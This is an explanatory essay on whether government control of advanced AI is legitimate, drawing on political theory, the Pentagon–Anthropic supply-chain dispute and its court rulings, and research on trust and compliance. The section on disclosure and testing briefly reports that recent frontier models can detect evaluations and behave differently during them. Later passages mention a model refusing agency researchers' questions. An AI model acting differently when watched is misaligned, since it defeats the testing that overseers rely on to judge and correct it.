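# The legitimacy of government control over advanced AI, and what happens in politics when it is lost

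## What does it mean for government control of AI to be legitimate?

Governments control AI when they make binding decisions about who may develop, release or use an AI system. Political philosophers usually call this control legitimate if the government has a right to exercise it, while social scientists usually call it legitimate if the people subject to it believe the government has that right. Control can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. A ministry may have excellent grounds for blocking a dangerous model while half the country suspects it of favouring a competitor, and the public may support a block that has no grounds.

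Most of this control applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may be ordinary the next, so any law that uses the term needs a way to update which models it covers.

### From disclosure to ownership

The lightest form of control is a disclosure rule. It requires a developer to tell a regulator or the public what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what has gone wrong with it, but leaves the decision to release the model with the developer. The European Union's AI Act, which also contains much heavier duties, imposes such rules on general-purpose models.

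Testing goes further because outsiders examine the model themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) tests models before release, but it relies on the companies' cooperation. Because a company can decline, this testing is not yet control, as it would be if the model's release depended on the result.

Both tools may weaken as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of overseeing powerful technology, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. Disclosure would fix much of the problem with the sentencing software, since anyone with statistical training could audit it if the vendor opened its files. Recent frontier models, however, can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, and even full access to the weights (the numbers that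 make up a trained model) and the training logs does not solve that. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. With only six cases, Rost could not tell whether oversight weakened because the systems were more capable or because the institutions overseeing the more capable systems were weaker.

Under licensing, nobody may train or release certain kinds of model until the state gives permission, and the state can attach conditions or revoke it. The state uses export orders to control which foreign customers may have chips, model weights or access to a running model. These orders can take effect overnight, and officials who cite national security tend to explain their decisions less.

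Procurement pressure relies on government spending rather than legislation. A government that buys a lot of AI can require changes to a model as a condition of a contract, or threaten to stop buying. This gives the government hardly any control over a company that sells nothing to the state. But such pressure can constrain a company that depends on government business more than a licence would, because the company cannot easily refuse and there may be no formal decision for a court to review.

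Ownership, where the state builds a model or takes one over, is at the far end of the scale. In *AI and Trust*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2023) argued for public models, built by universities, non-profits or the state and answerable to politics as well as to the market. A corporate model that the government licenses would not qualify. He wanted public models as a counterweight to corporate ones, which is far less coercive than seizing the companies. So ownership can be less coercive than its place on the scale suggests, and a form of control's place on the scale does not settle whether it is rightful.

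### A right to rule, and a belief in one

Normative legitimacy is the right to rule. Power has it if a sound justification for that power exists, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a sound justification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lays out the main views, including John Locke's seventeenth-century appeal to consent and John Rawls's twentieth-century test of whether the state could justify its coercion. Rost applies a version of Rawls's idea to AI oversight, asking whether each arrangement offers the people it binds reasons they could reasonably accept. Rost found legitimacy, measured this way, under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct or stop a system.

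The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a more practical test. An authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. This test suits technical regulation fairly well. A hospital wants a diagnostic model that does not invent findings, and it will probably do better by following a competent testing agency than by running its own trials. An agency that knows less than the hospital would not have legitimate authority over it under this test.

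Legitimacy is also a less demanding standard than justice. Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, so a licensing law might unfairly favour large companies and still be binding on small ones.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder has and uses it rightfully. The sociologist Max Weber built his account of political order on this belief. He traced it to long tradition, faith in a particular leader, or confidence in the legality of the rules, and he thought it held an order together more firmly than habit or self-interest could. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy, because a majority can be wrong about who has a right to what.

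Suppose a government frightens the public with inflated claims about a model and then shuts the model down, to general relief. The public now believes more strongly in the government's right to act, but the right itself has not changed. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, made this objection to Weber, whose influence on the subject he called "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only a belief, the powerful can produce their own through schooling, propaganda and public relations. Beetham wrote that this definition, taken literally, implies that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their publicity was poor.

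There is some evidence that it takes little for people to see government control as legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China. This held even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, and even when the policy was censorship of online speech. Signs of fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect.

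The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested discounting people's acceptance of a power when the power itself produced that acceptance. This test deals with crude propaganda, but it is harder to apply to frontier AI, where the government may hold much of the information about a model's dangers and public opinion then depends on what officials choose to release. Weber's defenders argue instead that acceptance has moral value of its own, because a state that people accept needs fewer threats to keep order. This is a good reason to want perceived legitimacy, but believing that a government has a right to control AI does not give it that right, so favourable polls alone cannot justify its control.

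Beetham checks a government's power against the beliefs people already hold, instead of asking whether they believe in its right to rule. On his account, a power relation is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". He asks whether the power follows established rules, whether rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and whether the ruled have shown consent through a public act, such as voting or signing an agreement, whatever their private motives. Each condition can fail separately. Breaking the rules is illegitimacy, while rules that no longer match shared beliefs leave a legitimacy deficit. GSDRC's *alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a summary from a research centre on governance and development, uses the term de-legitimation for what results when people withdraw their consent.

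A legitimacy deficit can develop before anyone complains. Beetham's example was the British electoral system, which allocated seats less and less in proportion to votes while the public's belief in representation did not change. An AI counterpart might be a country where people think experts should judge dangerous technology, but the testing agency has slowly filled with party appointees. Later authors do not always distinguish Beetham's position from the one he opposed. Abiri credits him with defining legitimacy as widespread belief, the definition Beetham attacks in his first chapter.

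### Legality, trust and popularity

Legality is the easiest of the neighbouring ideas to check, because a court can usually decide whether an official had the power under the law and used it as the law prescribes. Legality contributes to legitimacy but is not enough for it, because people can always ask whether the law itself is defensible. Abiri distinguishes thin legality from thick legality. Thin legality is the outward form of law, with public, stable rules that officials apply consistently. Thick legality requires that the political community writes the rules, hears reasons for them and can challenge them. An export office that publishes a clear list and sticks to it has thin legality even if nobody outside the office had any say in the list.

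Trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently and in one's interest. Someone may trust an AI company's engineers far more than any ministry and still think that nobody authorised them to set rules for a whole country. Citizens may also accept that the tax office has a right to collect taxes but expect it to mishandle their paperwork. Reliance does not prove trust, because, as Schneier pointed out, people often rely on the local police or a dominant company when they have no alternative. He expected the same with AI. Heavy use of a government-approved model would therefore be weak evidence that anyone trusted the model or the approval.

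The American political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific and diffuse support for an institution. Specific support is approval of what the institution has done lately, and it includes popularity, which is approval of a particular decision or of the people who made it. Diffuse support is a lasting attachment that survives decisions people dislike, and belief in the institution's legitimacy is one form of it. If a regulator suspends a coding model that a programmer depends on, the programmer may be furious and withdraw specific support, but still show diffuse support by believing that the country needs a regulator with that power.

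Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, wondered whether Watergate was moving Americans from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents, a shift that could be traumatic for a political system.

His scheme includes a "reservoir of goodwill" that keeps short-term anger from reaching deeper attachments. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, looked for it in 29 waves of a German panel survey that followed the same people between 2016 and 2024. Specific support fluctuated more than diffuse support, but the eight measures behaved like points on a single scale rather than two separate kinds of attitude. Changes in specific support did not come before changes in diffuse support; a shift in almost any measure tended to predict a shift in the others in the same direction. Earlier goodwill gave only weak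 protection. The survey covered one country, and the questions concerned government and democracy in general, not AI. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a well-regarded government can issue unpopular AI orders without weakening people's deeper support for it.

### Participation, procedure and results

The usual terms for how a government earns acceptance come from two scholars of the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from letting people take part in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from officials doing the work in between openly, competently and fairly.

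A licensing law for AI earns input legitimacy when an elected legislature debates it and hears from developers, users and critics. A testing agency earns throughput legitimacy when it publishes its criteria, gives reasons for failing a model and hears appeals. It earns output legitimacy if its decisions prevent a model from helping criminals break into hospital networks while still allowing hospitals to use beneficial models.

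Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for limited public participation, and participation for poor results, but that biased or corrupt procedure damages legitimacy however good the results are. Her point matters especially for frontier AI because the public can observe the procedure and cost of regulation much more easily than its results. A regulator that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to, and a sceptic can always reply that no catastrophe was coming.

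### Safe systems and the question of right

Even results that everyone could see would not settle whether government control of AI is legitimate. Abiri makes this argument about AI systems themselves, against the assumption that alignment will settle whether they are legitimate. Alignment is the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives and behave safely.

Abiri observes that AI systems already govern people in everyday ways by ranking speech, filtering job applicants and sorting claims. The people affected care whether the results are accurate, but they also care who set the rules, whether they can understand the reasons and whether they can challenge the outcome. Greater accuracy doesn't address these other concerns. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because even if a system meets its objectives, that doesn't show that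 anyone had the right to choose them for everyone else.

The main evidence is social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public came to dispute the right of a handful of firms to set the conditions of online speech. Meta responded in part by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its moderation decisions and publishes reasons. Abiri grants that such procedures can make the decisions less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta having that power in the first place.

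The example is less clear-cut than Abiri's argument requires, because much of the anger at platforms was about results (harassment, falsehoods, harm to teenagers). The crisis may therefore have been partly a reaction to how the platforms performed. How often the public turns against a system that works well, purely because of who controls it, is an open empirical question. The conceptual point still holds, since whether a system works depends on what somebody decided should count as working.

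A state that takes over control of AI from companies still faces the problem of legitimacy. Suppose a regulator has blocked nine models, and later evidence has shown it was right each time. The developer of the tenth may still ask who gave the regulator this power and where to appeal, and the regulator can't answer by pointing to its record. Abiri's remedies address these questions through recognised venues for making rules, explanations in a familiar form, and a real chance to contest a decision.

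### Three invented cases

Suppose a parliament spends a year on a licensing law, holds open hearings, publishes its reasons and passes the law by a recorded vote, but most of the public hates it because it delays products that people want. The law is legal, and on most accounts it is also normatively legitimate, because elected representatives made it in the open and gave reasons for it. (It might still fail Raz's test if the licensing office turned out to know less than the companies it licensed.) The law lacks popularity, or specific support. Careless polls mismeasure perceived legitimacy, which depends on whether people believe parliament had the right to pass the law. The question "Do you support the licensing law?" measures dislike, and someone who answers no may readily agree that parliament had that right.

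Now suppose a minister privately orders a company to switch off a model that has frightened people, though no statute gives the minister that power. The public learns that the government acted, but nothing about the order's terms or legal grounds, and polls show strong approval. The order has specific support and very likely perceived legitimacy, but that perception rests on the false assumption that the minister was entitled to give the order. Because the order lacks legality, it also lacks normative legitimacy on most accounts.

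In Beetham's scheme, the minister's order is illegitimate from the start, even though the public has not found out. This is so even if the model really was dangerous and the minister did the right thing. Breaking the law to stop a disaster can be right in one case without creating a standing right to issue such orders, just as breaking down a door to reach a fire does not make a passer-by a firefighter.

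A lawful order from a distrusted agency is harder to classify. For example, an agency might order a developer to withdraw a model, stay within its statute, publish its reasons and allow an appeal, while most people assume that it is incompetent or acting for a rival company. The order's normative legitimacy depends on whether that suspicion is true. If the suspicion is baseless, it does not affect the agency's right to give the order. If officials did act for the rival, the order can satisfy the letter of the statute and still lack any justification that the developer ought to accept.

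This public might or might not still see the agency as legitimate. People can think badly of an agency and still accept its right to decide, as they do with referees. But Beetham gives a reason to doubt that this acceptance lasts. The shared beliefs that support a power include the beliefs that its holders are fit to use it and that it serves a general interest, and this public no longer holds either belief.

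## Who has the better claim to control advanced AI, governments or companies?

Companies already hold a good deal of control over advanced AI. A developer decides whether to release a model, who gets access and which uses to forbid, and those decisions stand unless a government overrides them. Around the start of March 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a public debate on whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power over the technology. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute discussed Altman's posts in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* and sided with governments. He argued that a democratic state exists for all its people and has to answer to them, which gives it a legitimacy that companies in their present form lack.

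Spelled out, that answer is an argument with three premises:

1. Advanced AI gives those who control it power over people who did not choose to be under that power.
2. Nobody may rightfully hold such power unless the people subject to it have authorised them to.
3. Elected governments have that authorisation, and companies do not.

If all three are true, elected governments should have the final say over advanced AI, even where companies understand it better. This conclusion is about normative legitimacy, not public opinion.

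### Power that people did not choose

Some uses of AI clearly involve power over people who never agreed to it. A job applicant does not choose the model that screens applications, and nobody agrees to be a target of surveillance. A student who pays for a chatbot and can cancel next month is a much weaker example. When a bank uses a model to turn down loans, the bank has most of the power over the applicant, and the law already regulates banks. The model's developer has less direct power, but that power reaches further because the developer's training methods and terms of use affect thousands of such institutions.

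Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks competition protects people better than political control does, because no company has much power over anyone if customers can leave and rivals can enter. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which new firms and ideas keep displacing old ones. Officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects the market to stagnate as a result.

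Wroe doubts that AI markets will stay like that. Models are good at writing code, so a company with a small lead could use its model to build a better successor and pull away from everyone else. This forecast may be wrong. But even if competition lasts, it mostly protects customers, and the customer for screening software is the employer, who will look for what suits the employer rather than the job applicant.

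### Authorisation and the duty to explain

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a version of the second premise in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that opaque computational systems intensify existing power relations and create new ones, and that good results alone cannot justify this power. The right party must also hold it and use it through proper procedures. Members of the political community need to be able to tell whether the holder meets these conditions, and they can do so only if the holder can explain its decisions, including the part software played in them.

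On Lazar's account, the powerful therefore owe an explanation to the community as well as to the applicant rejected by software, because the community has to judge whether they should have the power at all. A government ministry that orders a model off the market and refuses to say why fails Lazar's test, and so does a company with a secret ranking system.

One objection is that people live under plenty of power they never authorised. Editors decide what is news, and employers decide who gets promoted. The usual reply is that elected legislatures permit this power and can limit it at any time. But AI companies can give the same reply. They operate under property, contract and company law, so they have a kind of indirect authorisation until a legislature withdraws it.

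That counts for less if lawmakers did not have anything like advanced AI in mind. A legislature that passed a law on software sales decades ago was not deciding that software companies should set the limits on automated surveillance. The second premise is more plausible if it concerns only the final say. Companies may then decide a great deal, as long as a public body accountable to voters could overrule them. This version does not require the government to build, own or run anything.

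### What an election authorises

Winning an election authorises people to use only the limited powers of their office. An elected president who wants to close a company still needs a law or a constitutional power that allows it, and courts can check whether there is one.

Defenders of government control can accept that officials sometimes give unlawful orders. Such an order goes beyond what voters authorised, and voters can correct it through the courts or at the next election. Customers and shareholders can put pressure on a company, but the people its models affect have no equivalent right to remove its chief executive.

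This reply assumes that the state remains accountable once it has powerful AI, which *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt. The paper defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, with consequences for them if they fail to act. It notes that governments regulate AI companies but also depend on them to run government operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. A regulator in that position can have the formal power to refuse and still hardly ever use it.

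However, the same paper gives one of the better arguments for state control. Each company can slow its own work but not its competitors', so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise. A government can bind every company at once, though only within its own borders.

Accountability also depends on the people who carry out the government's orders. Officials can leak, delay or resign, and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI lets a government carry out an order with fewer people, fewer people can refuse it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether AI agents would reproduce the motives and loyalties of human civil servants.

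### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier build on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the powers of state and society roughly balance. The corridor lies between the despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to suppress society, and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. Both state and society keep trying to gain power, so the balance needs constant adjustment, and a new technology can upset it.

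Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. They define AGI as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

AGI could make the state despotic by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AGI would let them analyse camera footage and other data continuously, without waiting for someone to report a crime. They could then punish small offences that police now overlook, even though lawmakers often write strict rules expecting officials to enforce them leniently. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall it. Few people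 would want such strict enforcement against every human driver.

AGI could also leave the state too weak to govern. Individuals and companies could use it to create false identities or financial structures that officials cannot untangle, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any agency could follow. New AI-run organisations could outcompete traditional institutions, including public ones. People would then have less reason to accept the authority of a state that could no longer do its job.

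Industrialisation upset the balance too. Factory work made it easier for large numbers of people to organise and harder for rulers to suppress them. Democratic governments adapted in the early twentieth century with social security and formal collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues conclude that free societies survive only if their institutions change, and that such change is not guaranteed.

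The corridor is only a way of organising possibilities. Nobody knows how wide it is or which danger is nearer, and both dangers can occur at once. A government could be able to watch every citizen and still depend too much on the company that supplies the software to refuse it anything. The effect of more state control therefore depends on whether the new power is over companies or over citizens.

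### Public projects and public shares

In posts that touched on nationalisation, Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but concluded that governments and companies may need closer partnerships. OpenAI had just signed an American defence contract, and Wroe expected some cynicism about Altman's motives.

Other proposals would give the government a financial stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that it should own half of each large AI company. Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have also held preliminary talks with companies about taking shares or sharing profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He rejects both as threats to competition, innovation and free speech, and prefers broad-based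 taxes or general regulations.

A state-led project would make an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern, less likely, since the government would have the most capable systems and the people who understand them. But it would also remove a check on the government. A private developer can refuse to let officials use its model in a particular way, or at least make them argue about it in public. In a state project, the same officials could direct both the agency that wanted to use the model and the laboratory that built it.

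A half share would leave the companies separate but give the government a financial interest in their growth, which would deepen the dependence that worries Rosenbacke and colleagues. Public models like those Schneier proposed fit the corridor better because they would give the public its own capacity without abolishing private rivals. Thierer's general regulations would also fit better if the state had enough expertise to enforce them. His alternatives still let an elected legislature set the rules, so his case counts more against state ownership and central planning than against giving elected governments the final say.

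### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of these arguments is a dispute between the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

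American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company later made special models for national security users, received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

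In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat it as essential to national security.

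Amodei refused on 26 February. In his public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had explained the two limits in emails to the Pentagon, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

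A developer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough to choose whom to kill. But whether surveillance law has fallen behind the technology is a political question, and nobody elected Anthropic to answer it. Still, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. If Amodei was right that the law had fallen behind, the Pentagon was asking for powers that Congress had never considered.

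On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. His order, posted on social media, called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

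Hegseth's post made the authorisation argument in its simplest form. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's detailed case in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted terms stricter than the law, had claimed a role in approving operations, and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

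Michael later traced the claim about approving operations to a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. His account is the Pentagon's best evidence of a veto. A commander should not have to call a supplier during an attack, so if Anthropic proposed this, the Pentagon had good reason to reject the contract.

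The department had much less reason to punish Anthropic for refusing. A refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. The authorisation argument supports the government's right to decide how its forces fight, but not a right to every company's product on whatever terms it likes, or to cut a company off from customers whose work has nothing to do with the military.

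### Two courts, one record

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, it challenged Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the designation under a 2010 military procurement law. In the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

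On 26 March, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California (Lin, 2026) that suspended the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and find another supplier. But on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the harm to Anthropic was financial and fairly contained, while the alternative was for judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

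On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, in violation of the Fifth. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the 2010 law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Anthropic had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not contradict this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

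Lin thought the government's own behaviour made that claim hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The government won on a few points, including a claim about the separation of powers, and Lin repeated that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier.

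Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The D.C. Circuit took a view closer to Thayer's and upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, and the majority held that this does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson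 dissented because she thought FASCSA requires malice.

The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had considered both incidents much less significant. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The concern about the operation came from an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

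The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit decided that Hegseth was responding to the rejected contract term, not to Anthropic's public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The court agreed that the Pentagon had skipped procedures required by FASCSA but called this harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the ruling and warns that the same reasoning could apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

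Much of the government's conduct was therefore unlawful under one statute, while a closely related act was lawful under another. Legality in this case depended heavily on whether Congress had written "adversary" or "any person". Neither ruling shows that the government met Lazar's duty to explain. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and Anthropic did not see the supporting documents until it had sued. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief to the D.C. Circuit in which seventeen former national security officials argued that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards.

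On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can use FASCSA to keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California injunction blocks the wider ban.

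### People without a vote

Both sides in this dispute spoke for Americans. Hegseth invoked the American people, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans. Anthropic's military terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. A person in Nairobi or Lyon whom an American agency watches using Claude has authorised neither the agency nor the company.

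Foreign customers are also vulnerable to government decisions. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company switched them off for everyone. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that one government can withdraw a frontier model from every user outside the United States within hours, and that no British model at the time matched the two that were withdrawn.

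According to the authorisation argument, power needs the authorisation of the people subject to it. American voters cannot give that authorisation on behalf of foreigners, so the argument does not give the US government a better claim than companies to power over foreigners. This does not show that companies should be in charge, because they don't give foreigners a vote either.

A defender of the state could answer that refusing to export something is not the same as ruling over people. Countries routinely restrict exports, and nobody thinks this entitles every buyer they turn away to a vote. This argument is convincing for a hospital that never had the model, but less so for one that has built its work around the model and loses it overnight. It does not address the case of the person under surveillance at all.

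Some democratic theorists go much further and hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applied to frontier AI, this would give most of the world a vote on American export orders, which no American government is likely to accept. Foreigners can be represented indirectly if their own governments negotiate for access or develop alternatives. Britain, for example, has announced a £500 million fund for its own AI. But this works best for countries with money or bargaining power. For everyone else, a more modest demand is that a government give foreign users notice and reasons before it cuts them off, which would not require giving them a vote.

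## Why does control of AI need public trust?

A government can have a right to control advanced AI and still struggle to do it. Inspectors cannot watch every hospital, employer and programmer that uses a model, so many people have to follow the rules without being checked. Regulators also need experts to help them, workers to report failures, and the next government to keep the rules. This cooperation could be harder to get if people do not trust the government. Researchers have studied some of the links between trust and cooperation for decades, but mostly in policing, nuclear power and food safety, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy.

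### Obeying when nobody is watching

The American psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Obeying the Law in America*, describes fear of punishment as a fairly weak reason for obeying the law. His main evidence is a study he ran in Chicago and published as a book in 1990. He interviewed a random sample of 1,575 residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked what they thought of the police and courts, how well they kept the law, and what had happened in any recent dealings with them. The second round let him see whether these encounters had changed people's views.

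People's own morality most strongly influenced whether they complied, followed by their belief that an authority is entitled to obedience, and lastly by the perceived risk of punishment. Their belief that an authority is entitled to obedience depended heavily on procedural justice, the sense that officials decide fairly and treat people with respect. People wanted a chance to speak, a neutral decision, respect for their rights, and officials who were honest and considered their needs.

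In Chicago's traffic courts, judges often dismissed the cases of drivers who turned up, reasoning that the trip was punishment enough. Tyler found that these drivers were angry, even though they paid nothing, because they had wanted to present their evidence. An AI developer could react the same way to an agency that clears its model after months of silence.

In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book, Hamilton (1991) praised the data but warned that the results on how views changed over the year most needed replication. Those results came from the smallest samples (only 291 people in the second round had a personal stake in a dealing with the police or courts), and other causal explanations could fit them. Hamilton also doubted that fair procedure would satisfy people in serious hardship. Similarly, someone who has lost a job to AI may not care how fairly the regulator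 ran its hearings.

Later research supports Tyler's sequence, from fair procedure to legitimacy to compliance, but makes the last step look weak. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies. Perceptions of fair procedure correlated at 0.47 with belief in legitimacy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That belief correlated at only 0.14 with compliance. Squaring 0.14 gives about 0.02, so differences in perceived legitimacy accounted statistically for about 2 per cent of the differences in compliance. (Most of these studies measured legitimacy as a mixture of trust and a felt duty to obey, so they cannot show which of the two mattered.)

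Fear of punishment does not explain behaviour much better. Tyler cites a review of research on American drug use in which the perceived chance of punishment explained about 5 per cent of the variation in use. The two figures concern different kinds of behaviour, but they give no reason to think that trust can replace enforcement.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study of 18-year-old men with long records of delinquency. The men's belief in legitimacy predicted how fairly they felt treated a year later, but feeling fairly treated did not predict their later belief in legitimacy. People may think a procedure is fair because they already accept the authority that runs it. If so, an open hearing by a distrusted AI agency might look staged.

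Even a weak effect could matter for AI rules that are hard to police, such as a ban on using models to profile tenants or write malicious software. Tyler and Mentovich (2023) warn in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that regulating through threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules and to the authorities that make them.

### Help that a government cannot easily order

A regulator can order a company to hand over a model, but testing it well takes skilled people who want to find its faults, and many of them work for the companies. In Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025), Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's work with government, said the company was losing money on its deal with the American national laboratories. She said the same engineering effort could bring in ten times as much from commercial work. Goodwill was hardly the only motive,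 since OpenAI announced a $200 million Pentagon contract days later. Still, a company that came to distrust the government could legally drop unprofitable work like this.

This sort of cooperation depends on the trust of specialists, who may distrust a ministry that the public likes. Cooperation between allied states also depends on the trust of voters in each country. A British minister who shares test results with Washington has to defend the decision to British voters, and Americans' trust in their own government will not help. The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models, which also cut off users in allied countries, probably made such decisions harder to defend.

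Incident reporting may depend more directly on wide public trust. A regulator cannot demand a report about a failure it has never heard of, so it relies on engineers, nurses and ordinary users to report what they see. The nearest evidence again comes from policing. Tyler writes that in American minority communities, where many people lack confidence in the police and courts, residents are generally less willing to help the police deal with crime.

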